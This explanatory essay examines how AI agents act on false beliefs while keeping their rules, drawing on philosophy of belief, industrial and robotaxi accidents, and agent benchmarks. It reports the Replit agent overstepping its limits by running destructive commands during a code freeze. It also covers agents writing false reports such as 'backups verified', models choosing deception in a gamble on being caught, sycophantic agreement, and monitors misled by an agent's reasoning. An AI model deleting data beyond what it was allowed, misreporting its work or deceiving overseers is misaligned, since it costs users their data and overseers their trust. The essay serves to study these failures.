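# Detecting false beliefs in AI agents, as distinct from violations of their rules

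## Beliefs, constraints and the difference between them

An AI agent is a computer system that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out over many steps. Most agents in use in 2026 run on a large language model, a neural network that developers train to continue text. The model reads files, web pages and the output of its own earlier commands, and writes the next command. Operators set rules about which folders an agent may touch, what it must record and when it must ask a person. An agent can keep every one of these rules and still do harm because it is wrong about its situation. It may mistake a live system for a simulation, or the only copy of a file for a spare. Checking the agent's conduct against its rules can miss such an error. To find it, an investigator has to establish what the agent believes and compare that with the facts.

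An agent works in a loop. It receives an observation, such as a directory listing or an error message, and updates its belief about its surroundings. It then chooses an action based on that belief and its goal. The action changes the environment, and the next observation comes from the changed environment. The environment state is the set of facts about the surroundings that determine what the agent's actions will do. The agent has no direct access to this state, so it relies on the belief it has built from its observations.

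Decision theorists write such a belief as a probability distribution, b(s). It gives each possible state s a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. The agent's credence in a statement, meaning the strength of its belief, is the sum of b(s) over all the states in which the statement is true. The textbook rule for revising credences is conditionalization, which Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, call the paragon of coherence over time: if the strongest thing learned is E, the new credence in anything is the old credence in it given E. For an agent that also acts, the rule has an extra step. After action a and observation o, the new belief in a state s′ is

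b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s), summing over the earlier states s.

The sum updates the old belief for the expected effects of the action. The factor in front gives more weight to states that would have made the observation likely, and the results are then rescaled to add up to 1. For a language model, the distribution is an idealised description of the agent, not a table that someone has written into the model, and it is useful to the extent that the agent's choices fit it.

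A stated constraint is a rule that operators put in the agent's instructions or that developers train into it. In the same notation, it is a condition on actions alone (a is allowed or not) or on states and actions together (a is allowed if s meets some condition). The difference between a constraint and a belief matters when the belief is wrong.

### An agent clearing storage

Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space on a server. The agent may delete files only inside one folder, must log each deletion, and must ask a person before removing more than 100 files. The folder holds 80 files of customer records, and a note beside them describes them as duplicates of files on another disk. That was true when someone wrote the note, but a technician has since wiped the other disk. The agent reads the note, deletes the 80 files and logs each deletion. It doesn't ask anyone, because 80 files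 is under the limit. It has followed all three rules and destroyed the only copy of the records.

An example with invented numbers shows where the error enters. Suppose the agent starts with a credence of 0.5 that copies exist elsewhere, and assumes that a note like this turns up 97 times in 100 when copies exist and 3 times in 100 when they don't. Reading the note raises its credence to 0.97. If deleting spare files is worth 1, deleting the only copies is worth −20, and leaving the folder alone is worth 0, then deletion has an expected value of 0.97 × 1 − 0.03 × 20 = 0.37, so the agent deletes. The break-even credence is 20/21, or about 0.95. If the agent had kept the same goal and rules but allowed for stale notes, and so raised its credence only to 0.90, deletion would have had an expected value of −1.1 and the records would still exist.

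Suppose the folder rule is changed to "delete only files that have a backup". The agent could check the old rule by reading its own command, which contained the path. Whether it follows the new rule depends on the contents of another disk, and the agent can only check the rule against its own beliefs. It has a credence of 0.97 that the deletion is allowed, so it goes ahead. But the disk has been wiped, so the deletion is forbidden and the agent breaks the rule while believing that it is following it. Under the new rule, an auditor who knows about the wiped disk can record a violation, which is some improvement, but the records are still lost.

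There is no sharp boundary between the two kinds of condition. For example, a path inside the permitted folder may be a link to a location outside it, so following even the rule "delete only inside this folder" can depend on a fact that the agent can get wrong.

Belief and rule can combine in four ways.

| | Rule kept | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| **True belief** | The agent has confirmed that copies exist, and deletes and logs the files | The agent knows that no backup exists, and deletes the files despite the backup rule |
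| **False belief** | Under the original three rules, the agent takes the only copies for duplicates and deletes them | Under the backup rule, the agent takes the only copies for duplicates and deletes them |

A compliance test uses an agent's actions or transcript to determine whether it kept its stated constraints. Under the original rules, the agent that destroyed the records passes. Under the backup rule, a test with access to the facts fails both the agent that knew those facts and the agent that was mistaken about them. The two agents' commands, log entries and damage may be identical, but they need different remedies. The mistaken agent needed to check the other disk, while the agent that knew would have deleted the files even after checking.

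In one case in the table, the agent follows the backup rule only by luck. Suppose a backup exists, but the agent is convinced there is none and deletes the files anyway. Anyone who checks only the outcome will pass this agent, even though it was willing to delete what it believed was the only copy of the records.

### Ignorance, lies, wrong goals and idle sentences

An agent has a false belief when it has high credence in something untrue, and it is ignorant when it doesn't have high credence in any answer. An agent that assigns a probability of 0.5 to copies existing has made no mistake yet, and with the values above it would leave the folder alone, because deletion has an expected value of −9.5. An agent that never considers whether copies exist is harder to classify. One test is whether it would have stopped if it had learned the truth. If so, it deleted the folder on the assumption that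 nothing in it was irreplaceable, and that assumption functioned as a belief whether or not the agent ever stated it.

Lying concerns what the agent reports. If the agent writes "duplicates removed" after the deletion, that false report is sincere if it believed the files were duplicates and a lie if it knew they were not. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind (2025), shows how easily an observer can mistake one for the other. The researchers told Gemini, Google's model, in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a rival model. It was very hard to get Gemini to drop this claim under ordinary questioning, and instructions merely to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself, so its false answers were honest even though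 they could look like lies.

The result was different with scenarios from MASK, an honesty test that gives the model a role, such as a secret service agent concealing a break-in from the President. A one-line instruction to stop role-playing almost always returned Gemini to its real identity. The model had been playing a role and may not have intended to deceive anyone.

A wrong goal is the hardest thing to distinguish from a false belief, because it can produce exactly the same behaviour. Smith and colleagues argue that an observer who knows two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions can guess the third. Animals want food and want to escape, so their actions are decent evidence of their beliefs. With language models, the goals are uncertain too. Suppose an agent deletes data that has no copies. It might have had a credence of 0.97 that copies existed and counted losing the data as a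 loss of 20, or it might have had a credence of only 0.10 and counted the loss as zero. An observer who sees only the deletion cannot tell whether the agent was wrong about the copies or did not care about losing the data.

Finding the content "the records no longer exist" somewhere in an AI system is not enough to show that the system believes it. The philosopher David Chalmers, who has proposed logging an AI system's attitudes as they arise, insists in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the attitude matters as well as the content. A system that believes a war has broken out is in a very different state from one that has a war as its goal. Supposition is another attitude. An agent that reasons "suppose these are duplicates; then deleting them frees four gigabytes" has not yet come to believe that they are duplicates.

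Language models also write sentences that don't affect their actions. The storage agent might end its report with "backups verified", a phrase common in such reports, even though it verified nothing and based no decision on that claim. The claim is false and may mislead the reader. But if the agent would have issued the same commands had it written the opposite, the claim is not evidence of the belief that led to the deletion.

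### When a machine may be said to believe something

All this assumes that a machine can have beliefs. Philosophers have defended two main accounts of what that requires, one based on whether attributing beliefs to the machine helps predict its behavior and the other on the machine's internal states.

Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that a system believes something if that belief figures in the most predictive interpretation of the system as an agent, and that nothing more is required. An observer can predict what a thing will do from its physics or its design. The observer can also treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and expect it to act accordingly. Dennett called this the intentional stance. The observer chooses whether to take this stance, but whether it predicts well is an objective fact.

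Dennett answers the worry that everything would count as a believer by asking whether attributing beliefs to a thing helps predict what it will do. Saying that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there doesn't help, because everyone already knew it would stay. Assuming that a chess computer sees the threat to its rook does help, because it predicts the computer's move when no other practical method does. A thermostat falls in between. It has a few states that resemble beliefs about the temperature, but the same mechanism connected to a water tank would regulate the water level, so very little ties those states to heat. If the thermostat also had eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, its mechanism would work in fewer other settings, and its states would be about something more specific. The states of an agent that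 reads notes, lists directories and compares files across disks are tied to particular things much more closely than a thermostat's are.

On Dennett's account, we should by default credit a system with the relevant truths that its experience has put within reach. A false belief needs what Dennett calls a "special genealogy", made up mostly of true beliefs. The storage agent's mistake grows out of its correct beliefs that there is a note, that the note describes the files as duplicates, and that notes of this kind are usually right. An investigator who explains a deletion by a false belief therefore has to explain where that belief came from. Dennett's example is a person who watched someone load a gun and then says "I didn't know the gun was loaded". It would take an extraordinary story to make that credible. It would be similarly hard to believe that an agent didn't know about the wiped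 disk if its transcript contains the technician's message about it.

The rival account requires a suitable representation inside the system. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, give a simple case in which a user mentions a personal detail and the model refers to it later in the conversation. A philosopher who follows Dennett may say that something there formed a belief and used it. A representationalist may agree, but will also want to find an internal state that has that content and plays a suitable part in the processing. The accounts differ on a system that Smith and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Ned Block, a vast table of stored replies. Its behaviour might closely fit an interpretation that attributes beliefs to it, even though nothing inside it corresponded to any belief.

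Agents built on language models may fit the representational view of belief better than one would expect. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that they meet the conditions set by Jerry Fodor, the view's best-known defender, because they reason in sentences that they store and consult.

On this argument, the agents' language of thought is English. *AI Wellbeing* concedes that a stricter functionalist, who requires the underlying mechanism to resemble human psychology, may deny that the agents have beliefs. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein require both internal representations and dispositions to act on them, and they find the evidence for those dispositions inconclusive.

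Herrmann and Levinstein make the requirement for a representation testable by setting four standards, each of which a candidate can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

The first requirement is accuracy, even in a search for false beliefs. A candidate reading of the model's beliefs must come out mostly true on matters where the model ought to know the answer and the researchers do know it. Otherwise it cannot help explain why the model performs so well. Researchers can use a reading to detect errors elsewhere only after it has proved reliable on settled questions, which is a version of Dennett's point about genealogy. Accuracy is not sufficient, because true statements on a list of settled facts are also "easy to verify online" and "accepted by most Westerners", and the reading may be tracking one of those properties instead. In earlier work the two philosophers tested a published method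 that identified true statements from a model's internal activity with over 80 per cent accuracy on common facts. Its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

Coherence requires the candidate to mark statements consistently with their logic and meaning. If it marks "these files have copies" as true, it should mark "these files have no copies" as false, and rewording either statement should not change the result. Researchers can check this without knowing which statements are true. But a candidate could pass this test while tracking something other than belief, such as what most Westerners accept.

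Uniformity requires a single method of reading a model's beliefs to work across subjects, such as file systems and cities. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this standard is for the investigator's benefit. A model might track truth differently for each topic, in which case it would have beliefs of a sort, but nobody could read them systematically. They also report weak evidence against uniformity, since the pattern that separates true from false can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

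Use requires that the model rely on the representation to produce its output. Researchers can test for this by altering the representation and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match. If they switch the storage agent's representation of "copies exist" from true to false and the agent still deletes the files, that representation is probably not the belief behind the deletion. But nobody has a full account of how a model gets from beliefs to outputs, so it is often unclear what change to expect.

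Herrmann and Levinstein looked inside the model partly because, in 2024, they saw little behaviour to study. They argued that a chatbot has no clear preferences, cannot collect on a bet and does little except emit text. That argument has weakened now that agents can delete files and run up bills, because such actions can contradict what an agent says. Smith and colleagues suggest that agents may therefore be better subjects than chatbots for studying belief.

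Sceptics reject any talk of AI systems having beliefs. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words like "knows" and "believes" make these systems seem more human than they are. The underlying argument is that a bare language model only predicts which words come next. *AI and World Models* (2026) states outright that language models have no beliefs, and that people imagine them because they attribute a mind to anything that converses. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a further objection, that a system trained only on text has no contact with the things the text is about.

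The argument from word prediction is the weakest of these. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, it infers how the system succeeds from what training rewarded. Evolution rewarded reproduction, and humans came to track the truth as a means to it. A model might likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text. The objection about contact with the world has less force against an agent that lists a directory, deletes a file and lists the directory again. The warning about human likeness stands, and *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) offers a sensible way to heed it, holding that everyday practice gives some reason, which can be overridden, to ascribe undemanding states such as belief to language models, while urging far more caution about consciousness.

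Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that a single inferred degree of belief predicts capable models' answers well, but they grant that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. This hardly matters for detecting errors. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term "quasi-beliefs", which leaves open whether the models have real minds. If an agent deletes records because it has a mistaken quasi-belief that copies exist, the records are lost just as they would be if it really believed this.

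As a working definition, an agent believes something if taking it to be true guides the agent's choices. This means that attributing the belief to the agent predicts what it does across a range of circumstances, and that the agent would act differently without the belief. An internal representation that meets Herrmann and Levinstein's standards is strong evidence of such a belief, but the definition does not require one. Having a belief in this sense does not imply that the agent is conscious.

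Under this definition, some questions about what an agent believes have no answer. Smith and colleagues illustrate the limits on how precisely a belief's content can be specified with someone who has left a keycard at home and may have no exact belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. Likewise, the storage agent may believe that copies exist but have no definite belief about where they are. Dennett holds that when a system's behaviour supports attributing contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about which one it has.

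### Whose belief it is

A single language model runs in many conversations at once, so the sentence "The model believes that the files are duplicates" is ambiguous. The ambiguity affects which system an investigator should question.

The model itself is a set of weights, the numbers set during training. These stay the same throughout a conversation, so they cannot be what changed when the agent read the note. The hardware is also a poor candidate. Beckmann and Butlin point out that one conversation may move from a server in New York to others in Texas and California, while a single processor handles several conversations at once. They consider the virtual instance more promising, meaning the model as it runs on one conversation, wherever the computing happens. Chalmers prefers the thread, a series of such instances that continue the same conversation in turn, even when the operator switches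 models partway.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks none of these is adequate, because only the transcript and the unchanging weights connect one step of processing with the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more carries over than the transcript. At each new word, the model draws on stored results from processing all the earlier ones. In Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized open model, processing the 101st word-piece draws on 64,000 separate channels (8 per layer, across 80 layers and 100 earlier positions), each carrying 128 numbers. This is a good argument for treating the running instance as one continuing thing, at least with respect to its beliefs.

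Which instances of the storage agent's model hold a belief depends on what the belief is about. Training may have put the belief that notes of this kind are usually right into the model's weights, and every instance may share it. Chalmers calls a standing belief of this sort dispositional, and contrasts it with an occurrent belief, which is active at the moment and shows in the network's activations. During one run, one instance picked up the belief that these 80 files are duplicates, which another instance has no reason to hold.

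A model can form different beliefs from the same evidence. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason through a single case several times, and after each run they asked repeatedly for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the runs. Questioning a fresh copy of the model after an accident is therefore an unreliable way to find out what the agent believed when it acted. If the agent had handed its work to a successor through written notes, the notes could have passed the belief on, and an investigation would need to examine the whole thread of work.

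The remaining candidate for the holder of an agent's beliefs is the persona, the character that a model adopts. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue against the view that such characters are mere projections in the user's mind, and Beckmann and Butlin also take personas seriously as holders of mental states. The distinction between the persona and the instance producing it matters in practice when an agent treats its task as fiction. The character may believe that the files are duplicates, while the instance believes that the whole server is a prop. If the server is real, the instance's false belief about it explains the loss of the files, because that belief allowed the command to be sent.

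## How an agent that follows its rules comes to act on a false belief

The storage agent destroyed the only copies of the records because it trusted a stale note. Other mistakes could have led to the same result. The agent might have assumed that a failed backup command had worked, or checked the disk just before the technician wiped it. It might have misunderstood what its delete command does, or forgotten, during a long job, a warning it had read at the start. Safety engineers studied errors like these in industrial plants long before anyone built agents on language models, and much of their account also applies to these agents.

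### Controllers that misjudge the process

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that in many modern accidents every part works as its designers intended. She says investigators miss these accidents because they traditionally look for a part that failed, such as a stuck valve or an operator who skipped a step. Leveson describes a system as a set of control loops, in which a controller (a person or a program) sends commands to a process and gets feedback from it. The controller chooses each command using its process model, meaning its beliefs about the current state of the process. If those beliefs are false, it can issue a command that would be right if they were true. The beliefs may be false from the start, through poor training or a software flaw, or become false later because feedback is wrong, missing or late.

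A process model is usually cruder than the probability distribution b(s). A program may store a single value, such as "valve open", without recording how likely that value is to be correct.

Leveson's main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warmed it with ethylbenzene. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst pellets, gas built up and the reactor exploded. The safety equipment had worked as designed until the vessel burst. Operators and designers believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this to be true, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests.

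The operators' instructions were wrong too. They left out the nitrogen flow, which everyone thought was unimportant. The operators had no display of how fast the temperature was rising. They thought the reactor was starting too slowly, so they added heat, and they thought the alarms were a normal part of a restart. Government inspectors had mainly checked that the company had the right procedures on paper, and those checks could not reveal that the catalyst had changed.

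### The Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then drove on for about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. Cruise commissioned an investigation, which included a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, and later filed it with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. It traced the second movement to the car's mistaken conclusion about where it had hit her.

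The car's collision detector located impacts using the tracking system's estimates of where nearby objects had been just beforehand. This tracking relied on lidar (laser sensors), but the pedestrian was so low and close to the car that the lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The detector placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise's protocol for a side impact was to pull over to the outermost lane, rather than make the emergency stop that would have followed a frontal impact.

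The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software didn't accept the position as a stopping place. The car stopped for about a twentieth of a second, then set off again and reached 7.7 miles per hour. Either error alone might have been harmless. The car would have made an emergency stop if the software had located the impact correctly, and it would already have met the requirement to be in the outermost lane if the map had labelled the edge correctly.

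Evidence of the mistake was available throughout. One camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop, and the software briefly detected the legs without identifying them. After 3.8 seconds, the traction control responded to her body resisting the car's movement. After 5.8 seconds, a mismatch in the wheels' rotation put the car into a mode intended for malfunctions, which stopped it three seconds later. The software had treated the wheel data as a sign of a mechanical problem and never concluded that someone was underneath.

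*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) also finds a failure of memory. The car had tracked the pedestrian for about 36 seconds, and its camera had captured the other car hitting her. It then lost track of her, and when it finally braked, it was reacting to an unidentified obstacle. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, compares this to forgetting that a pedestrian was nearby. Exponent held that the failure to classify her did not affect the car's second movement, because the protocol treats any unidentified object as a possible person. That is correct for the protocol as written, but Koopman objects to the protocol itself, which let the car move again without asking remote staff, despite recent evidence that someone had been hit and had then disappeared from tracking.

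Koopman also notes that the car may have broken a traffic rule several seconds earlier. California requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and the car sped up while she crossed its lane because it predicted that she would be out of the way in time. But the dragging resulted from the prescribed response to a side impact. Cruise recalled the software, which was running on 950 vehicles. Cruise stated that with the update the car would have stayed where it was, according to *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing summary from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency.

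Late feedback misled Cruise's staff too. Shortly after midnight, the communications team drafted a statement that the car had stopped completely after hitting the pedestrian. They didn't know the car had dragged the pedestrian. The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system didn't alert staff until 6:28 a.m., after it had uploaded all the car's other data.

### Measuring the errors of language-model agents

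In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often agents hallucinate, which they define as taking actions that don't fit their instructions, their history or what they can currently observe. They ran agents on tasks from six existing test environments, including websites, a simulated company and software projects, and looked for the points where the agents had misjudged their situation. They saved the agent's full input at each of these points as a snapshot, then gave the same snapshot to every model under test and had it produce only the next action. OpenAI's o4-mini generated variations on the snapshots and classified the actions as faithful, incomplete or hallucinated.

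In one snapshot, an agent has to write to several colleagues about their passwords. After finishing with Mike Chen, it tries to open its chat with Mark Johnson, but it gets the click command wrong and the screen stays on Mike's chat. The agent is still trying to do what it was asked, but it assumes that the switch worked, despite what is on the screen, and sends Mark's password to Mike.

The table gives the lowest and highest rates of hallucinated actions among the eleven models that Zhang and colleagues tested in full.

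| Situation in the snapshot | Hallucinated actions |
|---|---|
| The user's goal is impossible in this environment | 41–65% |
| An earlier action didn't have the expected effect | 21–56% |
| Someone asks a question the agent has no information to answer | 32–50% |
| The agent has been repeating an action without success | 23–59% |
| The instructions are ambiguous, incomplete or misleading | 20–49% |
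| Error messages have flagged the agent's earlier mistakes | 19–40% |
| An advertisement or notification pops up | 0–15% |

Across all situations, the rates ran from 29 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 44 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. These rates don't show how often agents err in ordinary work, because the researchers selected moments at which agents had already gone wrong. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested, which date from 2024 and early 2025. The judge, o4-mini, is another source of error, since it agreed with human labels on only 76 per cent of a sample of 160. The results are therefore better evidence of which situations lead to errors than of how often today's agents make them.

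MIRAGE-Bench also leaves out errors like the storage agent's, because it includes only snapshots that contain enough evidence for the right decision. Nothing in the storage agent's context contradicted the note, so deleting the files was faithful to that context. The row on misleading instructions covers only cases where the agent's surroundings reveal the flaw in the instructions. The benchmark's definition of hallucination includes overstepping the task's constraints, so a high score can reflect broken rules as well as false beliefs.

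### Two deletions in July 2025

In July 2025, the product manager Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. By his account, relayed in Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, he began with a simple request to move the files out of a project folder. Gupta published a post-mortem on 25 July. According to AI Incident Database's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025), the agent misinterpreted a single failed command and went on to destroy his work.

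The command to create the destination folder failed, but the agent believed the folder existed and began moving files into it. On Windows, a command to move a file into a missing folder can rename the file to the folder's intended name. The next file moved can then overwrite the first, which is the most likely explanation of the loss. The agent's only false belief was that the folder existed, since it correctly understood what a move command does when the destination exists. Listing the folder's contents before moving anything would have exposed the mistake. Gupta had asked for the files to be moved and the agent was trying to do that, so checking its commands against his request would have revealed little wrong.

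The same month, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted data from a live database. The AI Incident Database lists the two incidents as similar, but it describes the Replit agent as running unauthorised destructive commands during a code freeze, when nobody may change the system, so a compliance test would have recorded a violation in that case.

Red Hot Cyber's *AI assistants lie! After generating errors* (2025) treats both cases as agents acting on fictitious ideas about a computer system. This fits Gupta's account well. It may be true of the Replit case, but it can't fully explain it, because the freeze applied regardless of the database's state. The agent might have known the data were live and gone ahead anyway, or it might have broken the freeze believing its command was harmless. Investigators had to choose between the same two explanations in incidents involving Anthropic's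 Claude models in 2026.

### Losing track in long tasks

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long job the software around it has to drop old material or replace it with summaries. Suppose the storage agent writes early on, "backup probably complete, check before deleting", and a summary three hours later keeps only "backup complete". The original wording is gone, so the agent now treats something that was only probable as a fact and has no reason to check it before deleting.

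Zhang and colleagues exclude mistakes of this kind, which they attribute to limited memory. But their results show that keeping the history in context doesn't solve the problem. Even with the evidence against their beliefs still in context, models continued a fruitless series of actions in 23 to 59 per cent of the snapshots designed to test this, and they mishandled explicit error messages in 19 to 40 per cent.

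### Why experience may not correct the mistake

Learning from experience should remove false beliefs over time if the true hypothesis is among those the agent considers. Conditionalization shifts credence towards whichever of these hypotheses best predicts the observations, so if none of them is true, the agent settles on the least bad one and may stay there. The Cruise software received data from a trapped person's resistance to the wheels, but Koopman notes that its reasoning did not allow for a pedestrian who had just been hit and had vanished.

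Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, analyse this problem with a theory from economics known as Berk-Nash rationalizability. Let Q(y | a) be the true probability of outcome y after action a. The agent doesn't know Q. It considers a family of models Q_θ, one for each value of a parameter θ, and its hypotheses are misspecified if none of them matches Q. After long experience of choosing each action a with frequency π(a), it settles on the value

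θ* = the θ that minimises Σ π(a) D(Q(· | a) ‖ Q_θ(· | a)), summing over actions.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the model predicts outcomes drawn from Q. The agent then picks the action that looks best under θ*. An action is an equilibrium if taking it leads the agent to a belief under which that action still looks best. The weights π(a) allow a mistake to persist because the agent fits its beliefs to the outcomes of the actions it takes and gives no weight to actions it never tries.

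Xu and colleagues first apply this to an assistant whose users make factual errors. It can agree with them or correct them, and users approve of agreement with probability p and of correction with probability q. The assistant wrongly treats the two as opposites. If it thinks agreement wins approval with probability θ, it assumes that correction wins it with probability 1 − θ. When it agrees a fraction π of the time, its best-fitting belief is

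θ* = πp + (1 − π)(1 − q).

Suppose that agreeing with users wins approval with probability p = 0.6 and correcting them wins approval with probability q = 0.9. An assistant that always agrees sets θ, its estimate of how often agreeing succeeds, at 0.6 and concludes that corrections would succeed only 40 per cent of the time. It therefore keeps agreeing and never collects the evidence that would change its mind. An assistant that always corrects users sets θ at 0.1 and keeps correcting them. An assistant that has done both will favour agreeing only if it has agreed more than 80 per cent of the time. If p and q are both below one half, each action fails often enough to make the other look better, so the assistant alternates. Correcting users is the only lasting outcome when q is above one half and p is below it. An assistant that tried both actions and estimated their success rates separately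 would learn to correct users whenever q was greater than p.

In the second application, θ is the probability that a risky action fails, and the agent can only consider values within a certain range. However much experience it gains, its estimate settles on the value in that range closest to the true one. For the storage agent, losing the only copies is 20 times as bad as deleting spare files is good, so deletion is worthwhile only if notes about duplicates are wrong less than 1 time in 21, or about 4.8 per cent. Suppose they are wrong 10 per cent of the time, but the agent can't consider a rate above 2 per cent. Losses can raise its estimate to 2 per cent but no higher, so it keeps deleting files.

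If the agent could consider any estimate from 1 to 15 per cent, it would learn from its losses to stop deleting. But if an agent with that range never deletes anything, it learns nothing about the notes, and its restraint depends on whichever estimate it happens to hold. An agent whose range starts at 6 per cent never deletes anything, even where every note is accurate. Xu and colleagues recommend building in this sort of pessimism. That would replace a dangerous false belief with a safer one, but it works only when doing nothing does little harm. A car that stops in traffic after every minor collision also creates risks, which Cruise had designed the pull-over manoeuvre to avoid.

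### Testing the theory on language models

Xu and colleagues tested both predictions on six models, including DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. The models' weights stayed fixed. In each round, a model chose one of two actions and saw a record of its last ten rounds.

The first experiment tried 100 combinations of the two approval rates, with ten runs of 50 rounds for each. The results broadly followed the theory. Models nearly always corrected users when only correction had a high approval rate, and nearly always agreed when only agreement did. When both rates were high, the outcomes varied widely between runs, and when both were low, the models switched most often. But Xu and colleagues recorded only choices here, and didn't measure whether the models treated agreement and correction as opposites. A model that simply repeated whatever had just worked and switched after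 a failure would produce much of the same pattern.

The second experiment is more direct evidence that agents can fail to revise a belief. A safe action earned 10 points, while a deceptive one earned 100 if it succeeded and lost 100 if the model was caught. Deception therefore had the higher expected score only if the chance of being caught was below 45 per cent. System prompts gave the models different expectations about this risk. Models with an overconfident prompt, for example one that put the risk at no more than 10 per cent, chose deception almost every time, even when the true risk was close to certainty and their record of the last ten rounds was almost entirely losses. Models with a pessimistic prompt almost never chose deception, even when there was no risk. With a prompt that allowed for a wide range of risks, models deceived less as the true risk rose, but many still deceived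 some of the time when it was well above 45 per cent.

Xu and colleagues interpret the overconfident models' behaviour as a belief that no evidence can shift. But they set the supposed belief by instruction and didn't check that the models held it. A model may have treated the low risk as a premise of the game and kept gambling because the prompt seemed to call for it. Smith and colleagues faced the same ambiguity in Gemini's false claims about its identity. Asking the models for the probability of being caught in the next round, or offering them a side bet on it, would have helped to separate the two explanations.

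The result is worrying for operators under either explanation. System prompts often contain factual claims, such as "every machine on this network is a test copy". If an agent keeps believing such a claim when its own observations contradict it, one false line in its instructions can cause damage for as long as the agent runs. The models in the experiment also learned the result of every choice immediately, which made their task easier in that respect than most real work. The storage agent may never learn that the records are gone, and without that feedback even an agent with the right hypotheses would have no reason to change its mind.

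## Why tests of rule-following miss false beliefs

The storage agent would have passed a compliance test because it followed all three of its rules, even though it destroyed the only copies of the records. These tests differ in detail but have similar parts.

### The parts of a compliance test

A tester sets up a task and an environment in which the agent could break a rule, puts the rule in the agent's instructions and starts the agent. Software records the agent's commands, their results and the messages the agent sends. A judge, which may be a script, a person or another language model, compares this transcript with the rule and gives a verdict, usually a pass or a fail. Testers often repeat the test several times because the same agent can act differently each time.

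Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran a test of this kind on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve the customers of an airline and an online shop. Each agent received a policy document covering, among other things, fares, authorisation and when to pass a case to a person. GPT-4.1 played the customer. The agent could look up data, change records and send messages, and it attempted each task four times. GPT-5 then read the policy, the benchmark's reference information about the task and the full transcript, and marked the turn at which any failure occurred. The researchers rechecked a random sample of 150 of its judgements by hand and agreed with 89 per cent.

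The judge looked for four kinds of procedural failure: taking an action that the policy forbade, misstating the policy, claiming to have done something the agent hadn't done, and reporting data that differed from what the agent's tools had returned. The check on data comes closest to testing a belief, but it compares the agent's statements with the information the agent received, and that information may be wrong. If the airline's database mistakenly lists a flight as cancelled and the agent tells the customer it is cancelled, the agent passes the check because it reported its data faithfully. The storage agent would also pass, because its report of "duplicates removed" agrees with the note it read.

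### What the judge can see

To check the rule "delete only files that have a backup", a judge has to know whether a backup exists. Benchmark designers can supply this fact because they invented the scenario. When an agent works in a real company, the judge may have only the transcript, which contains the note that misled the agent and the agent's reasons for trusting it. The judge may then adopt the agent's false belief, as a monitor did in the Claude incidents of 2026 after reading an agent's reasoning. A more capable judge would not necessarily do better, because the transcript lacks the evidence that the backup disk had been wiped.

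Even a mathematical proof that an agent behaves safely can miss the agent's false beliefs. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) presents a way to prove facts about agents built on the belief-desire-intention design. Such an agent keeps a list of beliefs, a list of goals and a set of plans. Each plan can run only when the right beliefs are on the list. A model checker, which is a program that explores every possible run of another program, gives the agent every combination of sensor readings and checks whether a given property always holds.

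Ideally, engineers would prove that a harmful event never happens. This can be written □ ¬bad, where □ means "at every future moment" and "bad" is the event. But the proof would require a model of the real world, and that model would contain assumptions that are hard for its users to see. Dennis and colleagues instead prove that the agent always believes the event does not happen, which can be written □ Bel ¬bad, where Bel means "the agent believes that". This guarantees that the agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. They state that the guarantee covers the system's decisions and not their effects on the outside world.

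One example from Dennis and colleagues is a robot that searches a grid of nine squares for a person buried by an earthquake. If the robot is on a square and has no belief that a person is there, it records the square as empty and moves on. Dennis and colleagues proved that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it also believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. If the robot's sensor fails to detect the person, the robot records all nine squares as empty and leaves the person in the rubble. It still satisfies the property they proved, because it believes the area is empty.

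To prove that the robot will actually find the person, the researchers had to add three assumptions:

- The robot believes it can see the person exactly when they are in the same square.
- The robot believes it is in a given square exactly when it really is.
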